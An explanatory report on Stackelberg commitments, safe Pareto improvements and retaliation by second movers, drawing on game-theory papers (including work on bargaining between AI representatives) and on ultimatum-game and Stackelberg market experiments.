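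Against followers who are hostile whatever she does, the first mover needs her maximin strategy, which she can find with a single linear program. She chooses the probabilities p(s) and a guaranteed payoff w to maximise w, subject to the sum of p(s)u(s, t) over s being at least w for every follower action t. The program omits the follower's payoffs because she no longer relies on his motives. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the solution is to play U, which guarantees her 2. This is better than always playing D if more than half of followers are hostile whatever she does.

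A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can leave the first mover more exposed to an opponent who retaliates. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 1 can guarantee herself an average of 1.75 by letting her robot steal and choosing Project 1 a quarter of the time. If she uses the unilateral SPI, her robot can no longer steal, so she depends on player 2 to accept the gain she offers. If he denies the robot access instead, she gets 0.

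### Allowing for near-best responses

In a robust Stackelberg solution, the leader trusts the follower only partly. She assumes that he may choose any action that gives him a payoff within some margin δ of his best response, and that he will choose whichever of these is worst for her. The margin can represent his mistakes, her uncertainty about his payoffs, or the amount he would give up to hurt her.

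In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the first mover has to make R better than L for the second mover by more than a margin δ, so the probability p that she plays U must be below (1 − δ)/2. With a margin of 0.2, she plays U just under 40 per cent of the time, for a payoff of about 3.4. As the margin approaches 1, her best commitment approaches always playing D. Above 1, no mix of U and D gives him enough reason to play R, so she plays U, her maximin strategy.

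She can use this method without knowing the default, but she may then choose too small a margin. A margin of 0.2 leads to the same lottery in Bagwell's game as in Conitzer and Sandholm's, but it lowers the follower's payoff from 4 to 2.4 in the first and from 1 to 0.6 in the second. If he would sacrifice more after a bigger loss, she needs a larger margin in Bagwell's game, and she can't know that without looking at the default.

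### A race to commit

A follower who commits to retaliate has in effect moved first, so if such commitments pay, both sides have a reason to hurry.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies players who can bind themselves irrevocably, for example through self-executing contracts on a blockchain, and whose commitments can depend on one another. In its simplest example, one player has a coin and may give it to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin because the threat of annihilation is empty. If the second player can commit to annihilating them both unless she gets the coin, she gets it. Her commitment has the same form as one to punish unfair treatment, but she uses it for extortion.

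The other side can respond by punishing commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a British prime minister about to write secret orders telling submarine commanders whether to retaliate after a nuclear strike. Spies report that an enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would now invite an attack, while ordering none would leave the country defenceless. Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that committing first is generally an advantage.

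The order matters in Conitzer and Sandholm's game too. If the follower first binds himself to punish everything except plain D, the leader does best with plain D. If the leader commits first and can make her lottery depend on what he does next, she will play U with probability 0.49 if he leaves himself free to respond and 0.5 if he binds himself to retaliate. He expects 0.51 from staying free and 0.5 from binding himself, so he stays free and she gets 3.49. If both lock in their policies before either can see the other's, she plays the lottery, he punishes it, and they get 1.49 and 0.49, which is worse for both than the default.

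DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2026, describes a similar accident between two AI systems. Each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before learning that they are incompatible. They could instead promise to withdraw the demands if they clash, but each might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

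If each side commits to retaliate only when pushed below the default, and neither pushes, both policies can be in force without any retaliation. Two demands for 60 per cent, however, always clash because they add up to more than the whole. Both sides therefore have a good reason to prefer the default as the trigger for retaliation, provided that they agree on what it is.

One can also try to design the game so that nobody gains from committing. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can commit in any order. They compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute delivery of goods that did arrive and so lose a deposit.

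### Whether giving way rewards hostility

If leaders choose plain D whenever they suspect that a follower will retaliate, a follower gains half a unit by seeming likely to do so. He never has to carry out the threat, because leaders don't test it. Followers who would otherwise best-respond then have a reason to imitate the angry ones, and leaders face more hostility, or at least more threats of it.

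The condition does limit this reward. A follower can use the threat to protect his default payoff, but a leader who concedes only what the condition requires gives him nothing more. He therefore has less reason to extort her than someone who yields to any credible demand. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues make the same point about two countries dividing a territory. If one always adjusts its proposal to fit the other's, the other can demand any share it likes.

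However, a leader who follows the condition only because she fears retaliation has no reason to refuse demands for more than it requires. If player 2 in the Complicated Temptation Game has credibly committed to hold out for 3.9, she loses by refusing him, even though the SPI already leaves him above his default. To concede no more than the default, she needs a policy of her own, such as a reputation for never conceding more. She then has to accept some retaliation now to discourage later demands, much as the chain store accepts price wars.

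### Which default counts

One way players can disagree about the default is over how they would have played without commitments. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) address this problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a new example based on Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 3 each, and if both dare they lose 9 each. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this on his own, but the players can combine it with payments to turn every default payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. A player who would have got 5 still gets 5, and the other gets 3 instead of 1. If both would have dared, they lose 2 each instead of 9. The players can therefore accept the change without agreeing on who would have dared.

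They may also disagree about whether the game without commitments is the right comparison. If the leader has always been able to commit, and everyone expects her to, the follower in Conitzer and Sandholm's game expects 0.5 rather than 1, so the even lottery leaves him no worse off than he expected. Similarly, a small firm that has always set its output after a dominant rival may think of its usual profit as normal and never consider what it would earn if both chose at once.

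An SPI can't resolve this disagreement, because its guarantee is relative to a default that someone has already chosen. The leader could guarantee the follower the higher of the two payoffs, which lowers her own payoff by half a unit here. She should do so if more than a quarter of followers both measure their loss from 1 and would punish her for it. Her choice depends on which default followers have in mind, not on which is correct. She therefore has an incentive to lower their expectations by leading as often as she can, and a follower has an incentive to claim that he expected more.

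The default can also shift because players may bargain harder once they know an SPI will soften the consequences. In the desert example, a clash gives each country −3 by default, but 1 if the armies stay home. If Aliceland chooses its negotiator after learning this, it will want one who always demands. Demanding now gives it more than refraining does, whether Bobbesia demands (1 instead of 0) or refrains (2 instead of 1). Bobbesia reasons the same way, and both countries end up with 1. A country that would otherwise have had the desert to itself, for a payoff of 2, is worse off.

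DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard in insurance and describes two conditions that might prevent it. A player satisfies *participation independence* if she would have made the same demands had the other player not taken part in the SPI. She satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if she would have made the same demands had she known in advance that he wouldn't take part. A player who demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part satisfies the first condition, but she violates the second if she would have demanded only 50 per cent had she known he would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether a second player should insist on both.

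Unilateral SPIs are less vulnerable to this problem than joint ones because player 2's real payoffs have to keep their structure. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 2 therefore gains no more than before by choosing an aggressive representative. The structure of player 1's real payoffs does change, but the change makes her more willing to accept Project 2, which player 2 prefers.

### Safe gains that one side rejects

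A game usually has several SPIs, and players may rank them differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Macé and colleagues illustrate it with two countries that would otherwise go to war over territory. One will agree only to a lottery that matches each side's chance of winning the war, while the other insists on even odds. Both countries might prefer either lottery to war, yet still fight because neither accepts the other's proposal.

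When only one player can commit, she selects the SPI herself, but the follower may not like it. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, for example, plain D gives the whole gain to the leader. If the follower punishes it with probability q, she averages 3 − 2q, so committing leaves her worse off if q is above 1/2. She could instead promise him half a unit for playing R, which splits the gain equally and gives her 2.5. If he never punishes an equal split, this is better for her than plain D when q is above 1/4. That happens to be the same limit as before, but the leader now has to give the follower more than the safe Pareto condition requires.

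A first mover may also have to share the gain because the follower runs a risk by cooperating. One form of SPI is a surrogate goal, in which a player who expects threats gives her representative a new goal that she doesn't care about, hoping that others will threaten it instead of her real goals. The representative must give in to these surrogate threats as often as it would to real ones, or nobody would bother to make them. DiGiovanni suggests that the player can make surrogate threats slightly more attractive. Suppose a threatener would lose 10 by carrying out a real threat but only 9 by carrying out a surrogate one. If the representative is equally likely to give in to either, the threatener is better off by 1 when he has to carry out the surrogate threat, which compensates him for the chance that the player's commitment isn't what it seems.

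In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé note that a first mover who offers to renegotiate might also reveal private information to the second mover. If the second mover concludes that the first is desperate to avoid conflict, the second may turn down a fair offer to see whether a better one follows.

### Better than the default, but not than every alternative

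Oesterheld points out what he calls a justification gap in the theory of SPIs, which applies even if everyone agrees on the default and nobody resents the division. As DiGiovanni summarises it, an SPI makes all players better off than they would be under their default strategies, but that alone doesn't explain why they would choose it over some third option.

In the Complicated Temptation Game, if player 2 best-responds, a plain commitment to R1 gives player 1 at least as much as the unilateral SPI under every default, and more under three of the four. Player 1 should therefore prefer R1 by the same dominance argument that Oesterheld and Conitzer use to defend SPIs. That argument is a reason to prefer the SPI to the default, but not to R1, so the case for the SPI over R1 depends on the risk of a hostile response.

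One way to close the gap, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé attempt, is to look for a change that improves on *any* strategy a player might consider, not only her default. The change should make her demand safer whether she was going to demand a great deal or very little. She would then have no third option that the change couldn't also improve.

### When players individually prefer an SPI

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In one example, two assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The payoffs are (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2 and (1, 1) for slot 3, and both players get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each player may insist on her favourite slot because she is confident that the other will yield. Both then act sensibly given their beliefs, but the meeting never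 takes place.

A player can add a renegotiation step to the program she planned to submit. The new program computes the outcome of both sides' original programs. If that outcome is inefficient and the other program proposes the same improvement, such as meeting at slot 3, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, the new program behaves like the original.

Adding this step can't hurt her as long as the other program doesn't treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs don't agree on an improvement, she plays as she would have anyway, and if they do, she does at least as well. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain that others won't punish renegotiation, and prove that each player then weakly prefers to add the step, whatever else she believes. Since she may be indifferent, they also assume that she renegotiates in case of a tie.

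This leaves the SPI selection problem, because the programs have to propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They show that each player can then safely accept enough outcomes to guarantee both players what they call the Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome.

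In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each player, the same as at slot 3. In an example from Macé and colleagues, two countries divide a territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. A country gets nothing in its worst peaceful division, so the guarantee is 0 for each. The guarantee rules out war but leaves each country no better off than if it had conceded everything. Players who would have done better than the minimum by default keep their default payoff, so the result still meets the safe Pareto condition.

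A player can't safely offer everyone more than this minimum. If she also accepts outcomes that give the other player more and her less, he has a reason to remove her favourite outcome from his set so that the programs settle on one he prefers. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that for some beliefs, players therefore won't improve on the minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

The proof assumes that others won't punish players for accepting these outcomes, which is close to what the Stackelberg debate is about. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other player gains nothing from such punishment. But Stackelberg followers who reject low offers gain nothing in that game either. The assumption is reasonable for a conditional retaliator who punishes only when left worse off than the default, since these improvements never do that, but it is doubtful for one who wants an equal share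 of every gain.

### If one side moves first

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players commit independently, so their proof doesn't cover a first mover. The follower sees her offer before he decides how hard to bargain, and knows she can no longer withdraw it.

Macé and colleagues say they argue in unpublished work on this case that players still prefer to renegotiate, but only under stronger assumptions about their beliefs. Each player would use the program she would have used had the others refused to renegotiate, and would renegotiate only with players who do the same. This is participation independence, which is much harder to check when one side has moved first. The leader has to verify what the follower would have demanded if she had offered nothing, and he has a strong incentive to understate how much her offer has changed his demands.

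In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni lists several related open questions. A player might announce a commitment early to influence the other player's commitment, and advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as its content. Players might also rely on crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does. A published version of the renegotiation program invites such hard bargaining because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves an aggressive opponent with little to lose. DiGiovanni thinks the offer should depend on how the opponent bargains.

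Waiting might also hurt a player. DiGiovanni suggests that if SPIs are harder to agree on once someone has moved first, a player could lose the chance of one by committing too late. A player arguably has to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so that the representative who sets her demands has a real stake in the new goal. If she makes her demands first, she sets them without that stake and may ask for more than she otherwise would.

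DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé leave open what unilateral SPIs would look like in their framework. A follower who makes no commitment has no program for the leader to inspect, so she can't make her offer conditional on his not bargaining harder. She has to estimate the risk that he will, and the break-even rule then applies to the SPI itself. Suppose player 1 in the Complicated Temptation Game knows that the default is (T1, C1), which gives her 4. The unilateral SPI gives her 5 if player 2 plays as he would have by default, but only 2 if he takes her offer as a reason to hold out for Project 2. She should offer it only if she thinks the chance that he holds out is below one in three.

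## Ultimatum game experiments

To use the break-even rule, a first mover must estimate how often second players retaliate. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a positive offer is a hostile response in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sense, because the responder would have earned more by accepting.

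If the proposer can offer any whole number of cents, a responder who cares only about his own money gets at most one cent in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proposer acts as a Stackelberg leader because, under the rules, she can't revise her offer and he can't make a counteroffer.

### Offers and refusals at ordinary stakes

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), reported the first experiment. Each of 21 pairs bargained over a sum of 4 to 10 German marks. The average offer was 37 per cent of the sum, and according to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. Responders refused two offers, including one of 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only 2 proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of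 the 21 offers.

Proposers offered less in the second week but did not earn more. If refusals were unrelated to offer size, proposers kept an average of about 57 per cent of the pie in the first week and 52 per cent in the second. The true averages were probably lower, since responders tend to refuse the lowest offers.

Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. They included only standard games played for real money, and the median pie was $10. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent of the pie and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. The refusal rate ranged from zero to 40 per cent across experiments and varied much more than the offers did.

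These averages imply that proposers keep roughly 50 per cent of the pie, responders get about 34 per cent, and the remaining 16 per cent is lost to refusals. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an instinct for retribution may let human responders do better than subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts, and the difference is large, since responders get about a third of the pie instead of almost nothing. Proposers earn on average about what they would have earned by offering half to responders who always accepted it.

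In some experiments, responders must state the lowest offer they would accept before they learn the actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that this raises the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points, after controlling for the size of the pie and of the offer. A second player who instructs a representative in advance also decides before seeing the offer, so he may commit to more retaliation than he would choose after seeing it.

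### The most profitable offer

An equal split that everyone accepts gives the proposer 50 per cent. By the break-even rule, offering 40 per cent earns her more only if fewer than 17 per cent of responders refuse, and offering 20 per cent only if fewer than 38 per cent refuse.

The average refusal rate of 16 per cent is just below the limit at which an offer of 40 per cent would earn no more than an equal split. This average includes very low offers, which responders refuse more often. They therefore refuse 40 per cent offers less often than the average, so these offers earn more than an equal split. Responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent. With ordinary stakes, the most profitable offer is probably a little below half.

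The regression in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues does not show which offer is best. In it, the refusal rate falls by only half a percentage point for each additional percentage point offered, but the regression compares the averages of whole experiments, and the average offers lie between 26 and 58 per cent. Extending it to an offer of nothing would give a refusal rate of only 36 per cent and make nothing the proposer's best offer. Proposers who expect tough responders may also offer more, which would make responders look less sensitive to low offers than they are.

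### Larger stakes

Refusing 10 per cent of $10 costs a responder one dollar. If the stake is a year's income, refusing the same share costs him more than a month's pay, so one would expect fewer people to refuse.

Early evidence on whether higher stakes change behaviour was unclear. Several researchers raised the stakes by running experiments in poorer countries, such as Indonesia and Slovakia. Oosterbeek and colleagues read these studies as showing that refusals become rarer when more money is at stake, while the size of offers hardly changes. But *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) cites some of the same studies as evidence that responders don't markedly change their behaviour. The effect is hard to measure partly because proposers seldom make very low offers, so there are few observations of how people respond to them when the stakes are high.

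Andersen and colleagues dealt with this by using a design that produced many low offers. They ran the game in villages in northeast India with pies ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth roughly a year's income. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* reports that responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage of a larger pie, and that refusal rates approached zero as the stakes rose. Estimates from the meta-analysis also imply that going from the smallest pie in its sample to the largest, worth about 18 per cent of a country's annual income per person, lowers the refusal rate by 18 percentage points, which is more than the average rate.

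A first mover may face retaliation even when the stakes are high. In the ultimatum game, a responder gives up more by refusing a given share of a larger pie, but punishing a Stackelberg commitment need not become more costly as the stakes rise. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, player 2 loses nothing by punishing the even lottery, whether the payoffs are in dollars or in millions. The evidence from India is reassuring only if the first mover leaves him a margin that grows with the stakes. Even if she plays U with probability 0.49, he gives up as little to punish her, relative to the harm he does, as a responder who refuses an offer of about 1 per cent of the pie.

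### Differences between societies

Most of these experiments used students in rich countries. Henrich (2000) argued that results from the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon cast doubt on the assumption that people everywhere share the same economic reasoning. With a pie worth $160, Machiguenga proposers offered 26 per cent on average, and only one of the 21 responders refused. Henrich and colleagues then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and reported in 2001 that behaviour varied widely.

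The meta-analysis includes these results. The last column of the table shows roughly what proposers kept, again assuming that offer size did not affect refusals.

| Place | Experiments | Average offer | Refused | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru (Machiguenga) | 1 | 26% | 5% | 70% |
| Bolivia | 1 | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Western United States | 6 | 43% | 9% | 52% |
| Eastern United States | 22 | 41% | 17% | 49% |
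| Paraguay | 1 | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Japan | 3 | 45% | 19% | 45% |
| France | 3 | 40% | 31% | 41% |
| Papua New Guinea | 2 | 41% | 34% | 40% |

Responders in Bolivia refused no offers of around 40 per cent, but those in France and Papua New Guinea refused a great many. A first mover from one of these places could misjudge which offers a second player from another would refuse. In Papua New Guinea, some responders even refused offers of more than half. Henrich and his colleagues connect this with local gift-giving customs, under which someone who accepts a large gift takes on obligations to the giver. A second player may therefore refuse a commitment that benefits him if he thinks it will put him in the first mover's debt.

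It is harder to say how much nationality or culture explains these differences. Many of the entries rest on one or two experiments, usually in a single location. One comparison found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped the countries by region, they found significant differences in refusals but not in offers. Compared with the eastern United States, refusals were about 13 percentage points more common in Asia and 7 points less common in the western United States. National scores for individualism, trust or acceptance of unequal power did not explain how responders behaved.

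### What the proposer could have done instead

A responder may refuse a low offer because he dislikes getting less than the proposer, or because he resents her for choosing it. Sally Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, separated these motives by varying the source of the offer. Responders stated the smallest share of $10 they would accept, which averaged $2.91 when the offer came from the proposer, who would keep the rest, $2.08 when it came from a third person with nothing to gain, and $1.20 when it was drawn at random. A given offer was just as unequal in all three cases, so more than half of the $2.91 threshold depended on who was responsible.

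This is mildly encouraging for Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games, in which both countries agree to a public draw that may leave one of them worse off, because the loser can at least blame chance. A Stackelberg leader who commits to a lottery has less of an excuse, because she chose the odds.

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) held the offer fixed and varied the alternative in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. The proposer could always keep 8 points and offer 2, but the only other division open to her differed between games:

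| The proposer's alternative (hers, his) | Responders who refused 8–2 | Her average from 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 2–8 | 27% | 5.9 |
| None | 18% | 6.6 |
| 10–0 | 9% | 7.3 |

In each game, responders chose between 2 points and nothing. They were five times as likely to refuse when the proposer could have offered an equal split as when the proposer's only alternative was to offer less. If they had cared only about the outcome, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, they would have refused equally often in all four games. Some responders did dislike the inequality itself, since 18 per cent refused even when the proposer had no choice.

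When the alternative to 8–2 was 5–5, the proposer earned more by choosing 5–5, which responders almost never refused. Taking 8 instead of 5 earns more only if fewer than 38 per cent of responders refuse, and 44 per cent did. In the other games, the proposer earned more by choosing 8–2.

These results matter for a first mover who has many commitments to choose from. The more commitments she could have made, the more likely it is that one of them would have treated the second player better. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 2 can see that player 1 could have committed to R2 instead of R1, which would have given him 5 instead of 3. He would probably resent the commitment to R1 less if it were the only one player 1 could have made.

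Responders may also tolerate an unequal offer if they think the proposer has earned her position. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*. In one version, proposers were chosen at random; in another, they earned the role by doing better in a general-knowledge quiz, and the instructions described the game as a sale in which the proposer named a price. The average offer fell from roughly 44 per cent to roughly 31 per cent, without a significant rise in refusals. Because the wording changed along with the quiz, the whole difference can't be attributed to merit, but proposers evidently expected responders to accept less. By the same logic, a firm that leads its market because it built a better factory may be able to take more than one that leads because it was lucky enough to get a licence.

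### Whether the equal split is the default

If the default is that nobody gets anything, each of the refusals above is retaliation against a proposer who met the safe Pareto condition. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's remark about the symmetric equilibrium of the simultaneous version suggests that the default is an equal split. If the players would have split the money equally without a first mover, an offer of 20 per cent gives the responder less than half of his default, and his refusal supports the condition.

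The simultaneous version could be either of two games. One is the Nash demand game, in which each player names a demand. Both get what they asked for if the demands total no more than the pie, and nothing otherwise. Any two demands that total exactly $10 form an equilibrium, since asking for less gives up money and asking for more leaves both with nothing. With demands in whole cents, there are 1,001 such equilibria.

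Symmetry does not narrow these equilibria down to the equal split either, unless one also requires efficiency. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand the whole $10 and get nothing, because neither can gain by asking for less. In a third symmetric equilibrium, each player demands $3 with probability 3/7 and $7 with probability 4/7. A demand of $3 always succeeds, and a demand of $7 succeeds 3/7 of the time, so both are worth $3 on average. The players clash about a third of the time. An offer of $4 leaves the responder better off on average if this equilibrium is the default, but worse off if the default is the equal split.

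In the other simultaneous version, the proposer makes an offer while the responder sets the lowest offer he will accept. Chlass and Miettinen use this version as the baseline for an experiment on commitment in bargaining. Here too, any division can be an equilibrium. If the responder will accept nothing below $2, the proposer should offer $2, and if she offers $2, he can't gain by insisting on more. Because the players have different roles, there is no reason to call one of these equilibria the symmetric one.

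How people behave when neither moves first gives better support for the equal split. Nydegger and Owen (1974) let pairs of students bargain freely over a dollar, and every pair in identical positions split it equally. An equal split is therefore a sensible guess at the default in such cases. But responders in the ultimatum game usually accept offers of around 40 per cent, which is a fifth less than their default if that default is 50 per cent. On this reading, they tolerate moderate losses, and a first mover can profit by not fully meeting the safe Pareto condition.

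### When refusing still pays something

One can test what responders measure an offer against by changing what they get if bargaining breaks down. This amount is called the outside option or disagreement payoff. Suppose a responder can get $4 by refusing, while the proposer gets nothing. He should turn down $3 out of simple self-interest, and only a refusal of more than $4 counts as retaliation. The table shows the lowest offer out of $10 that he would accept under several rules:

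| The responder's rule | Outside option $0 | $2 | $4 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes anything at least as good as his outside option | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Dislikes getting less than the proposer (α = 0.5) | 2.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 6 |
| Wants half the pie, or his outside option if higher | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Wants his outside option plus half of what remains | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A conditional retaliator who regards his outside option as the default follows the first rule. The proposer can meet the safe Pareto condition by offering him exactly the value of that option, and can keep the rest without provoking retaliation.

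Knez and Camerer (1995), in *Outside Options and Social Comparison in 3-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, had proposers make simultaneous offers to two responders, each from a pie of $10. The responders had outside options of $2 and $4. They refused about half of the offers, far more than in similar games without outside options. The refusal rate stayed high over five trials, so the players did not learn to avoid breakdowns.

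Knez and Camerer attribute this to players interpreting "the amount being divided" in whichever way favours them. Suppose the proposer has an outside option of $3. If the players split the whole $10 equally, each responder gets $5. If they split only what remains after subtracting the outside options, the responder with a $2 outside option gets $4.50 and the one with a $4 outside option gets $5.50. The first responder would rather divide the whole $10 and the second would rather divide the remainder, while the proposer prefers the opposite in each case, so all three can sincerely ask for a fair division and still fail to agree.

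*Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining* (Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2017), a larger study of this question, compared a baseline with games in which either the proposer's or the responder's outside option was 90 or 150 units. Responders stated the lowest offer they would accept.

Both proposers and responders gradually demanded more as their own outside option rose. The responder's threshold therefore depends on what he would get without an agreement, so a fixed demand for half the pie can't explain it. But neither pure self-interest nor inequality aversion predicted the results well. Refusals also became more likely when the two outside options were very unequal, although proposers could have avoided refusals by purely self-interested responders by offering slightly more than the responder's outside option.

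Proposers offered an equal split significantly less often when either side's outside option was 150. The share of responders who demanded exactly half did not differ significantly from the baseline in any of the four comparisons, although one difference was close to significant. A proposer may therefore think a changed outside option justifies an unequal split when the responder does not.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Self-Serving Use of Equity Rules in Bargaining with Asymmetric Outside Options* (2013), derived three fairness rules from the principle that shares should match some agreed standard. Together these rules could explain 43 per cent of all offers. Proposers switched rules between situations and tended to choose the one that paid them most. Responders behaved similarly, so the two sides often disagreed and responders rejected many offers.

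*Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz, 2006) adds such biases to a model of inequality aversion. Kohnz distinguishes people who know that their sense of fairness is biased from naive people, who don't, and attributes breakdown in the ultimatum game to naive proposers. A naive first mover might offer what she considers a fair share of the gains and not foresee the refusal. To avoid this mistake, she needs to know how the second player sees the division, which she can't reliably judge from her own sense of fairness.

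Some of the additional refusals may occur simply because refusing costs the responder less. With an outside option of $4, he gives up only 50 cents by refusing $4.50, whereas without one he would give up the full $4.50. The proposer's own outside option also gives her more reason to make a low offer. Suppose she can offer $5.50, which he is sure to accept, or $4.50, which he might refuse. If she gets nothing after a refusal, the lower offer is worth making only if the risk of refusal is below 18 per cent. If she gets $3, the limit rises to 40 per cent. Both players therefore have more reason to risk a breakdown even if their ideas of fairness stay the same. This makes a higher refusal rate weaker evidence of a changed threshold than the responders' stated minimum demands, though even those may reflect the low cost of refusing.

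Outside options also affect the outcome when nobody moves first. In *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) studied the Nash demand game and a freer form of bargaining. Players reacted to both their own and their opponent's disagreement payoff, but much less than theory predicts for risk-neutral players. So if responders in the ultimatum game demand more when their outside option improves, they might be using the outside option as their reference point, or they might be thinking of the better deal they could have bargained for without a first mover.

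### What other responders get

Responders also compare themselves with one another. About half of Knez and Camerer's responders demanded more when they knew that the other responder was getting a higher offer. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told responders the average offer before they decided. This made refusals more likely and raised offers. The effect was about as large as the effect of telling responders the size of the pie, which they need to know to judge their share.

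In *Social Preference in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Riedl and Vyrastekova let either of two responders punish the proposer on their own, and varied whether the punishment hurt, helped or did not affect the other responder. Half of the responders chose strategies that depended on how their payoff compared with the proposer's.

This is a problem for a first mover who deals with several people and guarantees each only their default. If one follower's default is $2 and another's is $4, she can meet the safe Pareto condition by paying them those amounts. The first may accept $2 in private but object once he hears that the second is getting $4. She can keep the terms secret, as many employers do with salaries, or pay the first follower more than the condition requires.

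### What outside options cannot test

In all of these experiments, the responder can secure his outside option by refusing, so the proposer can never force him below it. If he is offered $3 and has an outside option of $4, he refuses, collects his $4 and has no loss he might want to avenge. The safe Pareto condition is instead meant for situations where the first mover's commitment has already put the second player's default out of reach. In Conitzer's game, once player 1 has committed to the even lottery, player 2 can't get back to a payoff of 1 and can only decide whether to make her suffer too.

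The outside-option experiments therefore show that some people retaliate even when an offer gives them more than a breakdown would. They can't show how much angrier people become when someone irreversibly makes them worse off. Huck and Müller's experiment comes closer, because followers couldn't undo a commitment that halved their payoff. When they observed the commitment perfectly, they punished it about 10 per cent of the time.

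A more direct experiment would separate the default from the payoff after a refusal. For example, one group of responders might expect $8 out of $10 unless the proposer stepped in, and another group $2. The proposer would then offer everyone $4, and a refusal would leave both players with nothing. If responders compare the offer with their default, the first group would refuse far more often than the second, but if they only want an equal share, both groups would refuse equally often.

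## Experiments with market leaders and security patrols

Market experiments are closer than the ultimatum game to the situation the safe Pareto condition addresses, because a follower can't return to his default once the leader has set her output. Researchers have also studied people who play attackers and know a patrol's schedule before choosing a target. These attackers often fail to best-respond too, but a first mover can't always persuade them with a better offer.

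### What leading is worth

Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, compared Stackelberg markets, where one firm chooses its quantity first, with Cournot markets, where both firms choose at the same time. The two firms sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the leader produces L and the follower F, each earns 24 − L − F per unit.

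The follower's profit is F(24 − L − F), which is highest at F = 12 − L/2. If the firms choose at the same time, each must best-respond to the other, so both produce 8 and earn 64. A leader who trusts the follower to best-respond expects to earn L(12 − L/2), which is highest at L = 12.

| Leader produces | Follower's best response | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 81 |
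| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 49 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |

When the leader raises her output from 8 to 12 units, she gains 8, only an eighth of her default profit, and the follower loses 28, almost half of his. Any output above 8 would push his profit below the default of 64, so she gains nothing under the safe Pareto condition.

She could earn the same 72 without hurting him if both firms produced 6, since he would then also earn 72. But his best response to 6 is 9, so this works only if he returns her restraint.

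### The price of retaliation

If the follower produces x units more than his best response, his profit falls by x² and the leader loses x on each of her L units, or Lx in total. A small retaliation therefore costs him much less than it costs her. The table shows his options against a leader who produces 12 units. The last column applies the break-even rule, assuming he would respond to 8 units by producing 8.

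| Follower produces | Follower's profit | Leader's profit | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (best response) | 36 | 72 | – |
| 7 | 35 | 60 | 67% |
| 8 | 32 | 48 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 17% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 11% |

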